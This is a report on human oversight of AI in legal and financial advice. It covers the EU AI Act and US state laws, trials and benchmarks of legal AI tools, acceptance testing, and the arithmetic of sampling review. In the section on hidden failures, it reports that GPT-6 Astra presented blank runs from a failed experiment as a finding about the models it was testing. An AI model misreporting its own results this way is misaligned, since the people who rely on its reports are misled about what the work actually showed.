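| Suggesting to a judge how the law applies to a case | Yes | It assists a judicial authority |
| Sorting emergency patients by urgency | Yes | The Act lists emergency triage |
| Diagnosing disease, if the software needs outside certification as a medical device | Yes | Product safety rules bring it in |

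Some of these distinctions are hard to justify by the size of the possible harm. Under the draft, personal pensions can fall within the insurance category. If the pension client lived in Ireland, software that set the terms of her personal pension could be high-risk, while software that judged whether it suited her would not be. Yet bad advice about the guarantee could easily cost her more than a slightly wrong price.

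Adding a human reviewer is not enough to take a system out of the high-risk category. The Act exempts systems on the high-risk list that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but the Commission interprets this exemption strictly. Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim may count as preparatory, but recommending what to do about that claim does not, even if an official makes the final decision. The exemption never covers a listed system that profiles individuals.

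None of these oversight duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and assisting judges, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. The Commission may relax Article 14 for those products where safety law already gives equal protection.

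Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers the type and model, so a developer can keep selling new copies of an old design. In 2028, for example, a bank could lawfully buy a credit-scoring system that wasn't designed to meet Article 14. A careful buyer will therefore write the oversight features it needs into the contract.

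### The Illinois and California laws

Two American statutes, each covering a single service, distinguish using software to support a professional from letting it make the decisions. Under Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, therapists may use software for administrative work and to help keep therapy notes, but the client must receive written notice and consent before it records or transcribes a session. The software may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. A therapist may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions, even if the therapist reviews what it does. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

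California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from using software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must decide whether treatment is medically necessary after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The ban doesn't mention approvals, which suggests that insurers may automate them. But the law's next sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to a clinician, so automating approvals carries some legal risk.

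Limiting human review to refusals is attractive because a wrongful refusal may deny a patient treatment, while a wrongful approval costs the insurer money. It also puts scarce clinical time where it is most useful. The EU draft, by contrast, leaves health claims handling off the high-risk list, although Article 22 of the GDPR still protects European patients from solely automated refusals.

However, a doctor can sign a decision without judging the case. In 2023, before California passed its law, ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* described a system at the American insurer Cigna that flagged claims for doctors to reject in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process denied nobody care because it concerned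 payment after treatment. California's requirement to consider the patient's own history is aimed at this kind of review, but it will work only if someone checks how long doctors spend on each case and which records they open.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such rules can make matters worse. The 41 policies he reviewed assume that people will notice when an algorithm is wrong and override it only then, but in experiments they often accept bad advice and reject good advice. Green argues that requiring a check that does not work makes a faulty system look safe, and lets the agency and its supplier blame the reviewer when the system fails.

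British evidence supports the second point. The ICO examined how more than 30 employers used automated decisions in recruitment, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026) reports that many organisations claimed to be outside the rules because they had human review, but carried it out inconsistently or superficially. The legal advantage of having a reviewer had led them to add reviewers who did little reviewing, and applicants did not know that a machine had in effect made the decision.

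Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives could approve the system.

The best reply to Green is that his evidence counts against reviewers who lack time, information or power, and a law can require all three. California's law specifies the clinician's qualification and the material the clinician must consider, so a regulator can check whether the review met those requirements. Unlike many of the officials in the policies Green examines, professionals have their own training and can lose their licence. Besides catching the machine's errors, an adviser who talks to the client can also learn facts that are missing from the file.

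This reply justifies some rules, but it is a weak defence of a rule that a firm can satisfy by showing that an employee clicked "approve". Licensed professionals can still have automation bias. Green's demand for evidence in advance also applies well to private firms. A firm that wants to rely on a reviewer should have to show that the reviewer changes outcomes that need changing.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, adds that debates about oversight focus on the professional and neglect the person affected by the decision, who also needs to be able to question it. UK law partly meets this need by giving people the right to make representations and to contest a decision. But people can use these rights only if they know that software made the decision and have the energy to object, so the rights are inadequate as the only safeguard for someone who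 is ill.

### Evidence of authority, time and information

The most useful record of reviewers' authority is a log of the cases in which they overrode the system, with their reasons. In *Human review*, the ICO recommends keeping such a log. The firm should also record what happened after each override. If managers regularly reinstate the system's answer, or if overrides count against a reviewer's targets, reviewers have no real authority. The ICO wants reviewers to be independent and able to influence senior decisions.

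Time is easier to measure, because the firm can compare the hours available with the caseload, as in the Cigna calculation, and check how long each file stayed open. To assess what information the reviewer had, the firm should check whether they opened the original documents or only the system's summary, since a reviewer cannot tell from a summary what it left out.

High agreement with the software is harder to interpret. In 2019 the ICO warned that a decision may be solely automated in law if reviewers routinely agree with the output and cannot show that they genuinely assessed it (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*, 2019). But a conscientious reviewer of an excellent system will also agree nearly all the time. To distinguish careful review from routine approval, the firm needs an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong.

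Suppose re-checks by a second professional show that 2% of recommendations contain a material error, and a reviewer approves 500 in a row. About ten of those were probably wrong. A reviewer who caught only half of such errors would override 1% of cases, and would approve 500 in a row with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. This reviewer is therefore almost certainly missing most of the errors. If the error rate were 0.1%, a reviewer who caught half of the errors would approve 500 in a row about 78% of the time, so the approvals would be only weak evidence of a poor reviewer.

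When a system is that accurate, the firm has to test the reviewer directly. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which the firm plants misleading information to check whether the reviewer's input is meaningful. A reviewer who repeatedly approves planted errors is not exercising meaningful control, even if their job description says they should, and the firm should not rely on their approval to exempt its decisions from the rules on automated decisions.

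## Test what the tool drafts well and where it fails

A firm that may lawfully use AI for a task still has to find out whether the tool does it well enough. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote in *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership, 2026) that AI had had only a modest effect on daily legal practice as of early 2026. Many lawyers avoided it altogether, and others kept it to narrow, low-risk uses. He thinks their caution was partly justified, because reviewing and correcting an AI draft often took longer than writing the document, or produced worse work, particularly when the lawyer was highly skilled.

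Surveys of AI use are hard to interpret unless they separate occasional use from routine use. A solicitor who once asked a chatbot to shorten an email and a solicitor who starts every letter from an AI draft can both truthfully say that they use AI. Chambers Associate, a careers guide, surveyed associates (salaried junior lawyers) at 64 law firms for 2026 and sorted the firms into tiers by how well they had integrated AI. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) matched 41 of these firms with their accounts. The top tier earned an average of $1.30 million per lawyer and the bottom tier $1.61 million, perhaps because firms whose clients could easily go elsewhere have more reason to cut costs. But the tiers are based on associates' opinions and don't measure how often lawyers use the software. A firm can measure its own routine use more accurately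 by counting how many of last month's letters began as AI drafts.

People without lawyers may have adopted AI faster. In US federal courts, the share of civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' cases, reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, after staying between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades. Zhang and colleagues found particularly large increases in several types of case that require a lot of drafting, which is consistent with people using AI to write their filings but does not prove it. They also cite evidence that judges dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often than others.

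### Trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis. Law students completed realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, a 2023 model, and the researchers timed them and marked the results blind. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and unevenly. Where it did improve, the weakest students gained most. The participants also guessed correctly which tasks the model had helped with most, which is mildly encouraging for firms that let staff choose when to use it.

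A second trial found clearer gains in quality. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared two tools from 2024 with no AI. Vincent AI uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, which means it finds relevant legal documents and then bases its answer on them. OpenAI's o1-preview is an early *reasoning model*, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. According to *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, published by Clio, which now owns Vincent AI, 137 students took part. Their six tasks were a client email, a research memo, an analysis of a complaint, a non-disclosure agreement, a motion and a persuasive letter. Productivity rose in five of the six, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. Neither toolmaker funded the work, though both gave the students free access.

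These figures replace the ones in a widely quoted preprint, which studied 127 students and reported productivity gains of 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. The preprint's detail on speed is still useful. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reported that students finished five of the six tasks 14% to 37% faster with Vincent AI and 12% to 28% faster with o1-preview. Cutting the time by 37% allows 59% more work per hour (1 ÷ 0.63 = 1.59), so the largest productivity figures evidently also reflect better marks. A firm planning staff time should use the time savings.

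Marks rose in four of the six tasks, by roughly 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. The non-disclosure agreement, the only transactional task, did not improve. Most of the gain came from clearer, better organised and more professional writing, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three tasks. Accuracy changed much less, improving only with o1-preview and only when students had to analyse a single document that the researchers had supplied. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* adds that Vincent AI made the work less accurate in one task. This should worry a supervising partner, because a busy reader notices polish first.

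The preprint counted 11 hallucinations in work done with o1-preview, 4 in work done without AI and 3 in work done with Vincent AI, as quoted in *Ready for Primetime* by vLex, which then owned Vincent AI. If the 762 assignments were divided equally among the three groups, o1-preview's total comes to about one hallucination per 23 assignments. These numbers are too small to rank the tools with confidence. If o1-preview made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 about 12% of the time. The published abstract claims only that Vincent AI avoids introducing more hallucinations.

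*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on checking instead of drafting. A court grants a default judgment when the defendant does not respond. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to build a system for Los Angeles debt cases that assesses whether a file meets seven legal requirements and cites the passages behind each answer. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review 12 cases each, with or without the system. Students who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and took 25.9% less time.

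The gains were largest where a reviewer must search many pages for one fact. Errors fell by 62% on the size of the debt when the lender wrote it off, but accuracy rose only from 90% to 91% on whether the amount requested matched the original complaint. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks in which a person can verify an answer faster than produce one, which is probably the most useful rule for choosing where to start. For example, an adviser might take half an hour to find a clause in a pension scheme's terms but can confirm a quotation in seconds.

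All three trials used students, who were new to the work. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cautions that most such experiments set narrow tasks over short periods in artificial conditions. An experienced solicitor has less to gain than a student from a competent first draft, but may spot its faults more quickly.

### Results for late-2026 models

The models in those trials are now old. Evidence on newer ones comes mostly from benchmarks, in which a model works alone on a fixed set of tasks and graders score the results. Zhang and colleagues collected the scores in the table below for LegalBench, Legal Research Bench and Harvey's benchmark. They work for micro1, which makes its own legal benchmarks, but the table includes none of those. The other scores come from Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* and *Finance Agent* and Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026). Surge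 AI sells training data to AI developers, so it benefits from showing that models still have gaps.

| Benchmark | Best score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBench: legal reasoning questions | 89% in October 2026, up from about 64% in early 2023 | Correct answers |
| Immigration Bench: 262 questions on US immigration law | 75% in October 2026 | Accuracy under experts' marking criteria |
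| Finance Agent: research tasks for financial analysts | 69% in November 2026 | Accuracy |
| Legal Research Bench: legal research | 55% in October 2026, up from 48% in July | Tasks with every criterion met |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark: complex legal matters | 25% in October 2026, up from about 7% in May | Tasks with every criterion met |
| DAYJOB: Tax: 50 professional tax assignments | 10.8% in October 2026 | Attempts with at least 95% of criteria met |

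Scoring rules explain much of the difference between the top and bottom rows. On Harvey's benchmark, the best model without extra software met about 83% of the individual criteria in June, but in October the leading model met every criterion on only a quarter of the tasks. If a letter has 30 points to get right, and the tool gets each right 95% of the time with independent errors, it gets all 30 right in only 21% of letters (0.95^30). In practice, errors tend to cluster in difficult files, so the share of perfect letters would be higher.

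A document that misses a criterion may still be usable, since the miss need not be a material error. It is also unclear how often a good lawyer would meet every criterion. Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, ran their system on all 1,251 matters in Harvey's benchmark and note that nobody has tested lawyers on it under controlled conditions. They estimate that a typical matter would take a lawyer 12.6 hours and their system about ten minutes, though both figures are rough. If they are even close, a tool that fails most of these matters could still save a lawyer a lot of time, provided that finding its mistakes takes less time than drafting the document would have.

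None of these tests covers personal financial advice. The Finance Agent tasks resemble an analyst's research on companies, which is very different from deciding whether the pension client should give up her guarantee.

In an October test, Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that called for judgement. Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% is still a failure, because a manager would have sent every one of these pieces back.

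In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others on Epoch's tasks. None met the standard for employees, even though those two lead Epoch's general index of AI capability. A firm should therefore not assume that the top model in a general ranking can do its particular work unaided.

### Failures that are easy to see and failures that are not

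The harm an error does depends partly on whether anyone notices it in time. The table lists five kinds of failure, starting with the easiest for a reader to detect.

| Failure | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A letter cites a court case that does not exist | Look the case up |
| Misread source | A letter cites a real case for something the court did not decide | Open the case and read the passage |
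| Out-of-date rule | A memo gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's oversight duties for credit scoring | Check the current law, not only the source cited |
| Wrong assumption about the client | A plan for a married couple treats them as unmarried | Compare the draft with the file, then ask the client |
| Omitted fact | A letter about merging pensions never mentions the guaranteed income | Read the whole file, knowing what such a letter should cover |

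Invented sources have had most of the publicity, partly because courts have penalised lawyers for them. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (May 2024) reported that legal AI tools hallucinated on at least one in six test queries. Such a count can include more than fake cases. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) also describes errors in which a tool mischaracterised or misapplied real cases. A firm can use ordinary software to check whether a case exists, but someone has to read the judgment to learn whether it supports the argument.

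Even that reading can miss out-of-date rules. If a model quotes text written before the law changed, the quotation will still match a genuine source word for word. The memo in the table, for example, would have been correct until the EU postponed those duties in July 2026.

Surge AI's tax benchmark contains examples of the last two kinds. In one assignment, a separating couple asked how to divide their retirement accounts. Claude Opus 5.5 stated that they were not legally married and recommended keeping the accounts separate, which Surge AI describes as a plan built on an unverified assumption. In another, the client supplied the wrong assumption. A company that services industrial silos believed it operated only in Alabama, but its own dispatch log showed crews at work in five states. A draft that relied on the client's account could miss taxes owed in the four other states.

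In a third assignment, a woman named Anna, who had moved out of her flat in August 2024, asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. GPT-6 Astra correctly confirmed that either date would let her exclude up to $250,000 of her gain from tax. But she would lose the exclusion if the sale slipped past August 2027, because she would no longer have lived there for two of the previous five years. None of Astra's five answers mentioned this deadline, while all five of Opus 5.5's did. An adviser who checked only the sentences Astra wrote could find them all true and approve the advice, even though the missing deadline could lose Anna a large tax break.

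Hidden failures like these seem to make up a growing share of errors. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the model's weak spots are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. In October, Epoch found a similar problem when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment. The limit on answer length was too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and the model's report presented these blanks as a finding about the models under test. An audit assistant could make the same mistake by treating a failed data export as evidence that a client had lost its invoices. If Mollick is right, checking citations will catch a shrinking share of the errors that matter, and a firm that tests only for fake cases will be falsely reassured.

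### How a firm can run its own test

A firm needs to know how often the tool makes mistakes in letters to the firm's own clients. It can find out with an *acceptance test*, a trial on the firm's past work before anyone relies on the tool. The test should cover one narrow task, such as drafting letters that recommend whether to merge two workplace pensions, because "financial advice" is too broad to test.

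The firm starts with closed files and removes the original advice so the tool cannot copy it. It should then work out the right answers again instead of trusting the old ones. In the Los Angeles study, the court had granted all 92 default judgments in a random sample of requests, but the researchers found defects in six that should have prevented judgment. A firm that treated the court's decisions as correct would have marked a tool down for spotting those defects. Worledge and colleagues had three trained law students assess each file separately and took the majority view. At an average of 14 minutes per assessment, 188 files needed about 130 hours. Pension files would take longer, so working out the answers will probably be the most expensive part of the test.

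The firm should test the tool on different files from the ones it uses to improve its instructions. If it uses the same files for both, staff will adjust the instructions until the tool handles those particular files, and the score will overstate how well the tool performs for new clients. Worledge and colleagues used 20 files to improve their instructions and kept 168 for testing.

Randomly chosen files contain too few problems to test a tool properly. The 204 reviews in each group of the Los Angeles study included only six defects in the chain of ownership of the debt, so catching one more would have raised the success rate by 17 percentage points. Two of the other requirements had no defects at all. A firm therefore has to add difficult cases on purpose. For pension letters, these might include:

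- a guarantee that appears only in an appendix to the scheme's terms
- two documents that give different figures for the client's income
- an illness that the client mentioned in a phone call but not on the form
- a rule that changed after the file closed
- a file that lacks a vital fact, so that the right response is to ask for it

The firm should report results for these cases separately. Suppose the tool makes material errors in 3 of 150 ordinary files (2%) and 15 of 50 difficult ones (30%). The firm can use the ordinary files to estimate the everyday error rate, and the difficult ones to identify which features of a file should trigger escalation to an adviser. It can't use the combined rate of 9% for either purpose.

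The advisers who mark the drafts should not know which ones the AI wrote, because knowing could make them harsher or more lenient. The firm therefore mixes the AI drafts with letters that its own staff wrote from the same files, and puts them all in the same format. The staff letters also provide the human comparison that Harvey's benchmark lacks. A tool that makes material errors in 2% of letters looks better if experienced staff make them in 4% of the same letters. Markers will sometimes disagree, so the firm needs a third person to settle those cases.

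Markers should count material errors, because an average quality score can hide them. A well-organised letter that omits the guarantee might score 90% and still lose the client a secure income. The firm should define "material" before it sees any results, for instance as an error that would change the recommendation, cause the client a loss, miss a deadline or break a rule. Markers should also record which of the five kinds each error belongs to, so that the firm can tell whether it needs better citation checks or a better fact-find.

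A small test cannot show that a tool rarely makes errors. If a tool makes material errors in 5% of letters, there is about a 5% chance (0.95^60) that a sample of 60 letters will contain none, so 60 clean letters cannot rule out an error rate just under 5%. Ruling out a rate of 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 clean letters. If the firm finds material errors in four of 200 letters, its best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%.

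The tool can also produce a good draft from a file one day and a bad draft from the same file the next. If an error appears in one run out of five, a single run will miss it 80% of the time, while five runs have a 67% chance of showing it at least once. Running the difficult cases several times takes little work compared with preparing them. The firm can also test whether changing a detail that should make no difference affects the results. When Worledge and colleagues replaced defendants' names with ones that suggested a different race or sex, the system's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point.

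A test should measure the time from when the adviser opens the file to when the letter is ready to send. Suppose an adviser takes 60 minutes to write a letter unaided. With AI, preparing the file takes 10 minutes and checking the draft takes 25, so a usable draft saves 25 minutes. If one draft in five is so poor that the adviser starts again, the average time rises to 10 + 25 + 0.2 × 60 = 47 minutes, and the average saving falls to 13.

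The firm must repeat the test whenever the model changes, and its contract should require the supplier to say when that happens. Updates come quickly. Fable 5.1 shared the lead in Epoch's October test, and by mid-November Epoch was testing Fable 5.2. It is best to run both versions on the same held-out files and compare the results file by file, because similar error totals can hide different errors. If the old version made six material errors and the new one makes five, four of those five may be in letters that the old version got right. Advisers who have learned where the old version goes wrong would then look in the wrong places. The firm should also add a few new files to each round, in case staff have started to tailor their instructions to the old ones.

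An update can also justify handing over more work. Epoch dropped one basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. That rate is good enough for charts because anyone can spot a bad one and ask for another. A client can't tell from a pension letter that it leaves out the guarantee, so the firm should set a much stricter pass mark for those letters.

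## Decide how much of the output to check

Once a firm has measured how often a tool makes material errors, it must decide how many of the tool's live outputs a professional will read. Reading every draft in full can use up most of the time the tool saved, but if nobody reads them, clients are left to find the errors. A firm can start by checking every output and cut back later. When Garfield launched, its founder told Legal Futures (*SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*) that he was watching all the documents in live claims and planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach" once he was confident in them. Utah's prescription pilots also reduce review in stages. Confidence alone is a poor reason to cut back, so a firm should decide in advance which tasks could qualify for sampling and how many clean results would justify the change.

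### Five criteria for sorting tasks

The SRA's supervision guidance (2026), updated in June after *Mazur*, is mainly about solicitors supervising other people, but most of its risk factors apply just as well to AI drafts.

According to the SRA's *Effective supervision*, a firm should consider how much harm defective work could do to clients and others. The most serious examples are imprisonment, deportation and other serious harm with little scope for redress, so it matters whether the harm can be reversed as well as how large it is. The firm should also consider whether the client is vulnerable and how much judgement the work needs, because work that relies heavily on judgement usually carries more risk of error than routine administration. The SRA also lets a firm rely on a standard process if staff pass non-standard issues to a supervisor, though this works well only when few cases depart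 from the standard.

The SRA's list omits how easy an error is to detect, which matters a great deal for AI. In Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026), Rafael Patron, who teaches in Milan and writes about AI, points out that a junior's research note usually shows where the writer was unsure, through a hedged sentence or a thin paragraph. An AI draft tends to read as finished throughout.

A firm can recover some of these clues by making the tool cite its sources and state its confidence. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six financial document tasks through four AI models. When the tool gave only its answers, reviewers had to check all of them because they had no basis for skipping any. When it also cited passages and stated its confidence, they had to check about 49%, and errors in the final output stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. Most of the documents were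 synthetic and cleaner than real ones. On summaries of real fund filings, the stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A firm should therefore test the stated confidence on its own task before relying on it.

The table applies all five criteria to a letter chasing an unpaid invoice and to advice on transferring a pension with a guaranteed income.

| Criterion | Letter chasing an invoice | Pension-transfer advice |
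|---|---|---|
| Size and reversibility of harm | A wrong amount causes delay, and a second letter corrects it | The client may lose a secure income for life |
| Judgement needed | Little, if nobody disputes the debt | A lot, because several courses may be defensible |
| Ease of detecting an error | The invoice shows the right amount | The client may not notice for decades |
| Client vulnerability | Usually low for a business creditor | Often high, because of age, illness or limited savings |
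| Departures from the standard | Few, and mostly obvious | Many, because families and schemes differ |

A firm can also divide the work on a single file. In one of the SRA's fictional case studies, a firm handles injury claims from road accidents. Unauthorised staff draft the instructions to medical experts and summarise their reports, but the solicitor decides whether each report is adequate and whether it supports the claim. The firm could let AI do the drafting and summarising and still leave those two decisions to the solicitor.

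### What the SRA accepts as a sample

Where work is broadly low-risk and standardised, the SRA accepts that a supervisor might see only a small sample. The sample should include work that the supervisee did not ask the supervisor to look at. People ask for help with cases they find difficult, so a supervisor who sees only those cases will not find unnoticed mistakes in the others. Software that escalates unusual files creates the same problem, because a supervisor who reads only those files cannot tell whether the software missed any.

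Another of the SRA's case studies suggests how to choose the sample. Twelve paralegals at a consumer claims firm worked from a process map, and some of them sent standard letters that did not reflect information the firm already had. As part of the remedy, the firm told supervisors to pick several live files at random from each claims handler every month. Live files are a good choice because the firm can still correct any mistakes it finds.

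For high-risk work, however, a supervisor might need some awareness of every file, and lack of time is no excuse. In a third case study, a firm does so much high-risk work that nobody could realistically read every file, so its supervisors check a small sample. The SRA would not consider this effective supervision and says the firm should provide enough supervisors for the work it takes on.

AI will put more firms in this position, because it makes the number of drafts grow much faster than the number of reviewers. A reviewer who has 30 hours a week and needs 20 minutes per letter can review 90 letters a week. If AI doubles the output to 180, either half of the letters go unread or each gets ten minutes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence from patent offices that examiners searched less and granted more patents after promotions that cut their hours per application, and that those patents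 were less valid on average.

*Queue & AI* (2026) models how reviewers choose which drafts to examine. In the model, busier reviewers need stronger warning signs before they examine a draft, because time spent on it delays the rest of the queue. A client's risk is no lower in a busy week, even if examining fewer drafts may be a sensible way to limit delays. A firm should therefore set a minimum level of review in advance and produce drafts more slowly when reviewers cannot keep up.

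The June revision expanded the guidance from nine pages to 24, according to Legal Futures, but only two short paragraphs cover the supervision of AI-assisted work. The SRA tells firms in those paragraphs to consider what effective supervision looks like and to ensure "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement". It does not say whether reviewing a sample would be appropriate, but the wording could allow it, and the SRA had already licensed Garfield, whose founder planned to use sampling.

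Under one of the SRA's factors, a supervisor can check less of the work of someone who has done similar work well for a long time. The nearest equivalent for an AI tool is its record on the firm's own files, but an update can make that record out of date at once. After an update, the firm should return to closer review until the new version has its own record.

More guidance may follow. Legal Futures' *Ethics, AI, wellbeing and supervision to the fore in competence review* (2026) reported in October that the SRA is due to add provisions on AI and supervision to its statement of solicitor competence. In November, Legal Futures' *Competence in an AI world* (2026) noted that neither the SRA nor the barristers' regulator yet provides a practical way to assess whether a lawyer oversees AI-assisted work effectively. The SRA does expect solicitors to record why they designed their controls as they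 did. A firm that checks only a sample of its output will find this much easier if it can show its calculations.

### When reviewing every item is worth the cost

Reviewing every item is worthwhile when it prevents more loss than it causes. The calculation needs six quantities for each kind of task:

- p, the chance that a draft contains a material error
- d, the *catch rate*, which is the share of material errors that a reviewer finds
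- L, the average loss when an error gets through
- c, the cost of reviewing one draft
- f, the chance that a reviewer spoils a correct draft
- k, the average cost of a spoiled draft

Without review, the expected loss on each draft is p·L. With review, the firm pays c, and the errors that the reviewer misses still cost p·(1 − d)·L. Reviewers also spoil some drafts that were correct, which adds (1 − p)·f·k. Review is therefore the cheaper option when:

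c + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·k < p·L

Subtracting p·(1 − d)·L from both sides gives a simpler rule:

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·k

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent rule for software that reads financial documents. The basic version leaves out spoiled drafts, but Lonkar wants firms to measure how often reviewers change correct output. A firm that counts only the machine's errors would miss these changes.

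The figures below are illustrative, and they assume that reviewers never spoil a correct draft (f = 0).

| | Routine letter | Pension-transfer advice |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p) | 1% | 3% |
| Catch rate (d) | 60% | 60% |
| Loss per error (L) | £400 | £40,000 |
| Cost of review (c) | £15 | £200 |
| Expected loss that review prevents (p·d·L) | £2.40 | £720 |
| Decision | Read a sample | Review every case |
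| Error rate at which full review breaks even | 6.25% | 0.83% |

For every 1,000 routine letters, the firm would spend £15,000 on review to prevent £2,400 of losses. Reviewing the pension advice is worthwhile, although the errors reviewers miss would still cost an expected £480 per case.

UK firms often have no choice about whether to review the pension case. The FCA handbook requires a pension transfer specialist to give or check advice on pension transfers, and the FCA expects a specialist who checks advice to check all of it and confirm that any recommendation suits the client. The requirement does not apply if the only protected benefit is a guaranteed annuity rate, a promised rate for turning savings into an income. If that is the guarantee in the 58-year-old client's smaller pension, the firm has to decide for itself how much to check, and on these figures it should still review every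 case.

The loss from an error should include what the client loses as well as what the firm pays. Many clients never discover the error, so a firm that counts only the compensation it expects to pay will check too little of the output.

Checking only part of each draft can save money even when a full review would cost more than it saves. Suppose half of the errors in the routine letters are wrong amounts. If comparing the amount with the invoice costs £1 and catches 90% of these errors, it prevents £1.80 of expected loss per letter (0.5% × 90% × £400). The firm should then check the amount in every letter and read only a sample in full.

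Spoiled drafts matter more as tools improve. If the error rate in the pension advice fell to 0.5%, a £100 review would prevent £120 of expected loss and would just be worthwhile. But if reviewers also spoiled 1% of the correct drafts, at a cost of £5,000 each, the average cost of a review would rise to about £150, which is more than the loss it would prevent.

The rule compares reviewing a draft with sending it unread, but sometimes neither is good enough. If reviewers caught only 10% of the errors in the pension advice, a £200 review would prevent £120 of expected loss. Sending the advice unread would carry an expected loss of £1,200. An adviser who could write it from scratch for £600, with a 1% error rate, would reduce the combined cost and expected loss to £1,000. Ahuja makes a related point about work that relies heavily on judgement, where a tool may not pay for itself because checking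 its output costs nearly as much as making the decision.

Underestimating the error rate is usually worse than overestimating it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this with an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs containing nine figures each. When Lijo told the reviewer that the error rate was a tenth of its true level, it checked seven fewer figures than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may behave differently, but underestimating is also worse in Lijo's mathematical model of checking. When errors are common enough to justify checking either way, the loss from believing that a tool is ten times better than it is is almost five times the loss from believing that it is ten times worse.

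Many firms may not have these figures. In 2025 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, found that audit firms did not use formal monitoring to quantify how AI affected audit quality, according to the law firm Linklaters.

### How many clean items justify less checking

Sampling is useful because the error rate is an estimate and can change. If a firm knew the exact rate and it never changed, the rule would lead it to review every item or none. Reading one routine letter prevents only £2.40 of expected loss, but reading a few hundred shows whether the error rate is still near 1% or has risen above 6.25%, where reviewing every letter would be worth the cost.

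The acceptance test described earlier needed about 300 error-free letters to rule out an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence. The exact number is 299, the smallest sample size n for which 0.99^n, the chance of finding no errors if the error rate is 1%, is below 5%.

Auditors use the same arithmetic. A table from the American accountancy profession, reproduced in McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, gives an upper limit of 1.0% when a sample of 300 items contains no deviations. One deviation raises the limit to 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. An auditor who finds one deviation needs a sample of about 500 to bring the limit back to 1.0%.

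These numbers hold only if the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer catches only 60%, then at a true error rate of 1% they will find errors in 0.6% of letters, and the firm needs 498 clean letters instead of 299. With 299, it could rule out only rates above about 1.7%.

A firm can use the break-even point in the table as its standard instead of 1%. To stop reviewing every item, it needs to show that the error rate is below that point. With a 60% catch rate, that takes 79 clean items for the routine letter and 598 for the pension advice. A tool that makes material errors in 3% of pension cases would almost certainly fail that test. Lijo works through a similar example in minutes instead of pounds. In that example, an undetected error takes ten hours to put right, and checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above about 0.85%. A firm needs 352 clean drafts to show that its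 tool's error rate is below that.

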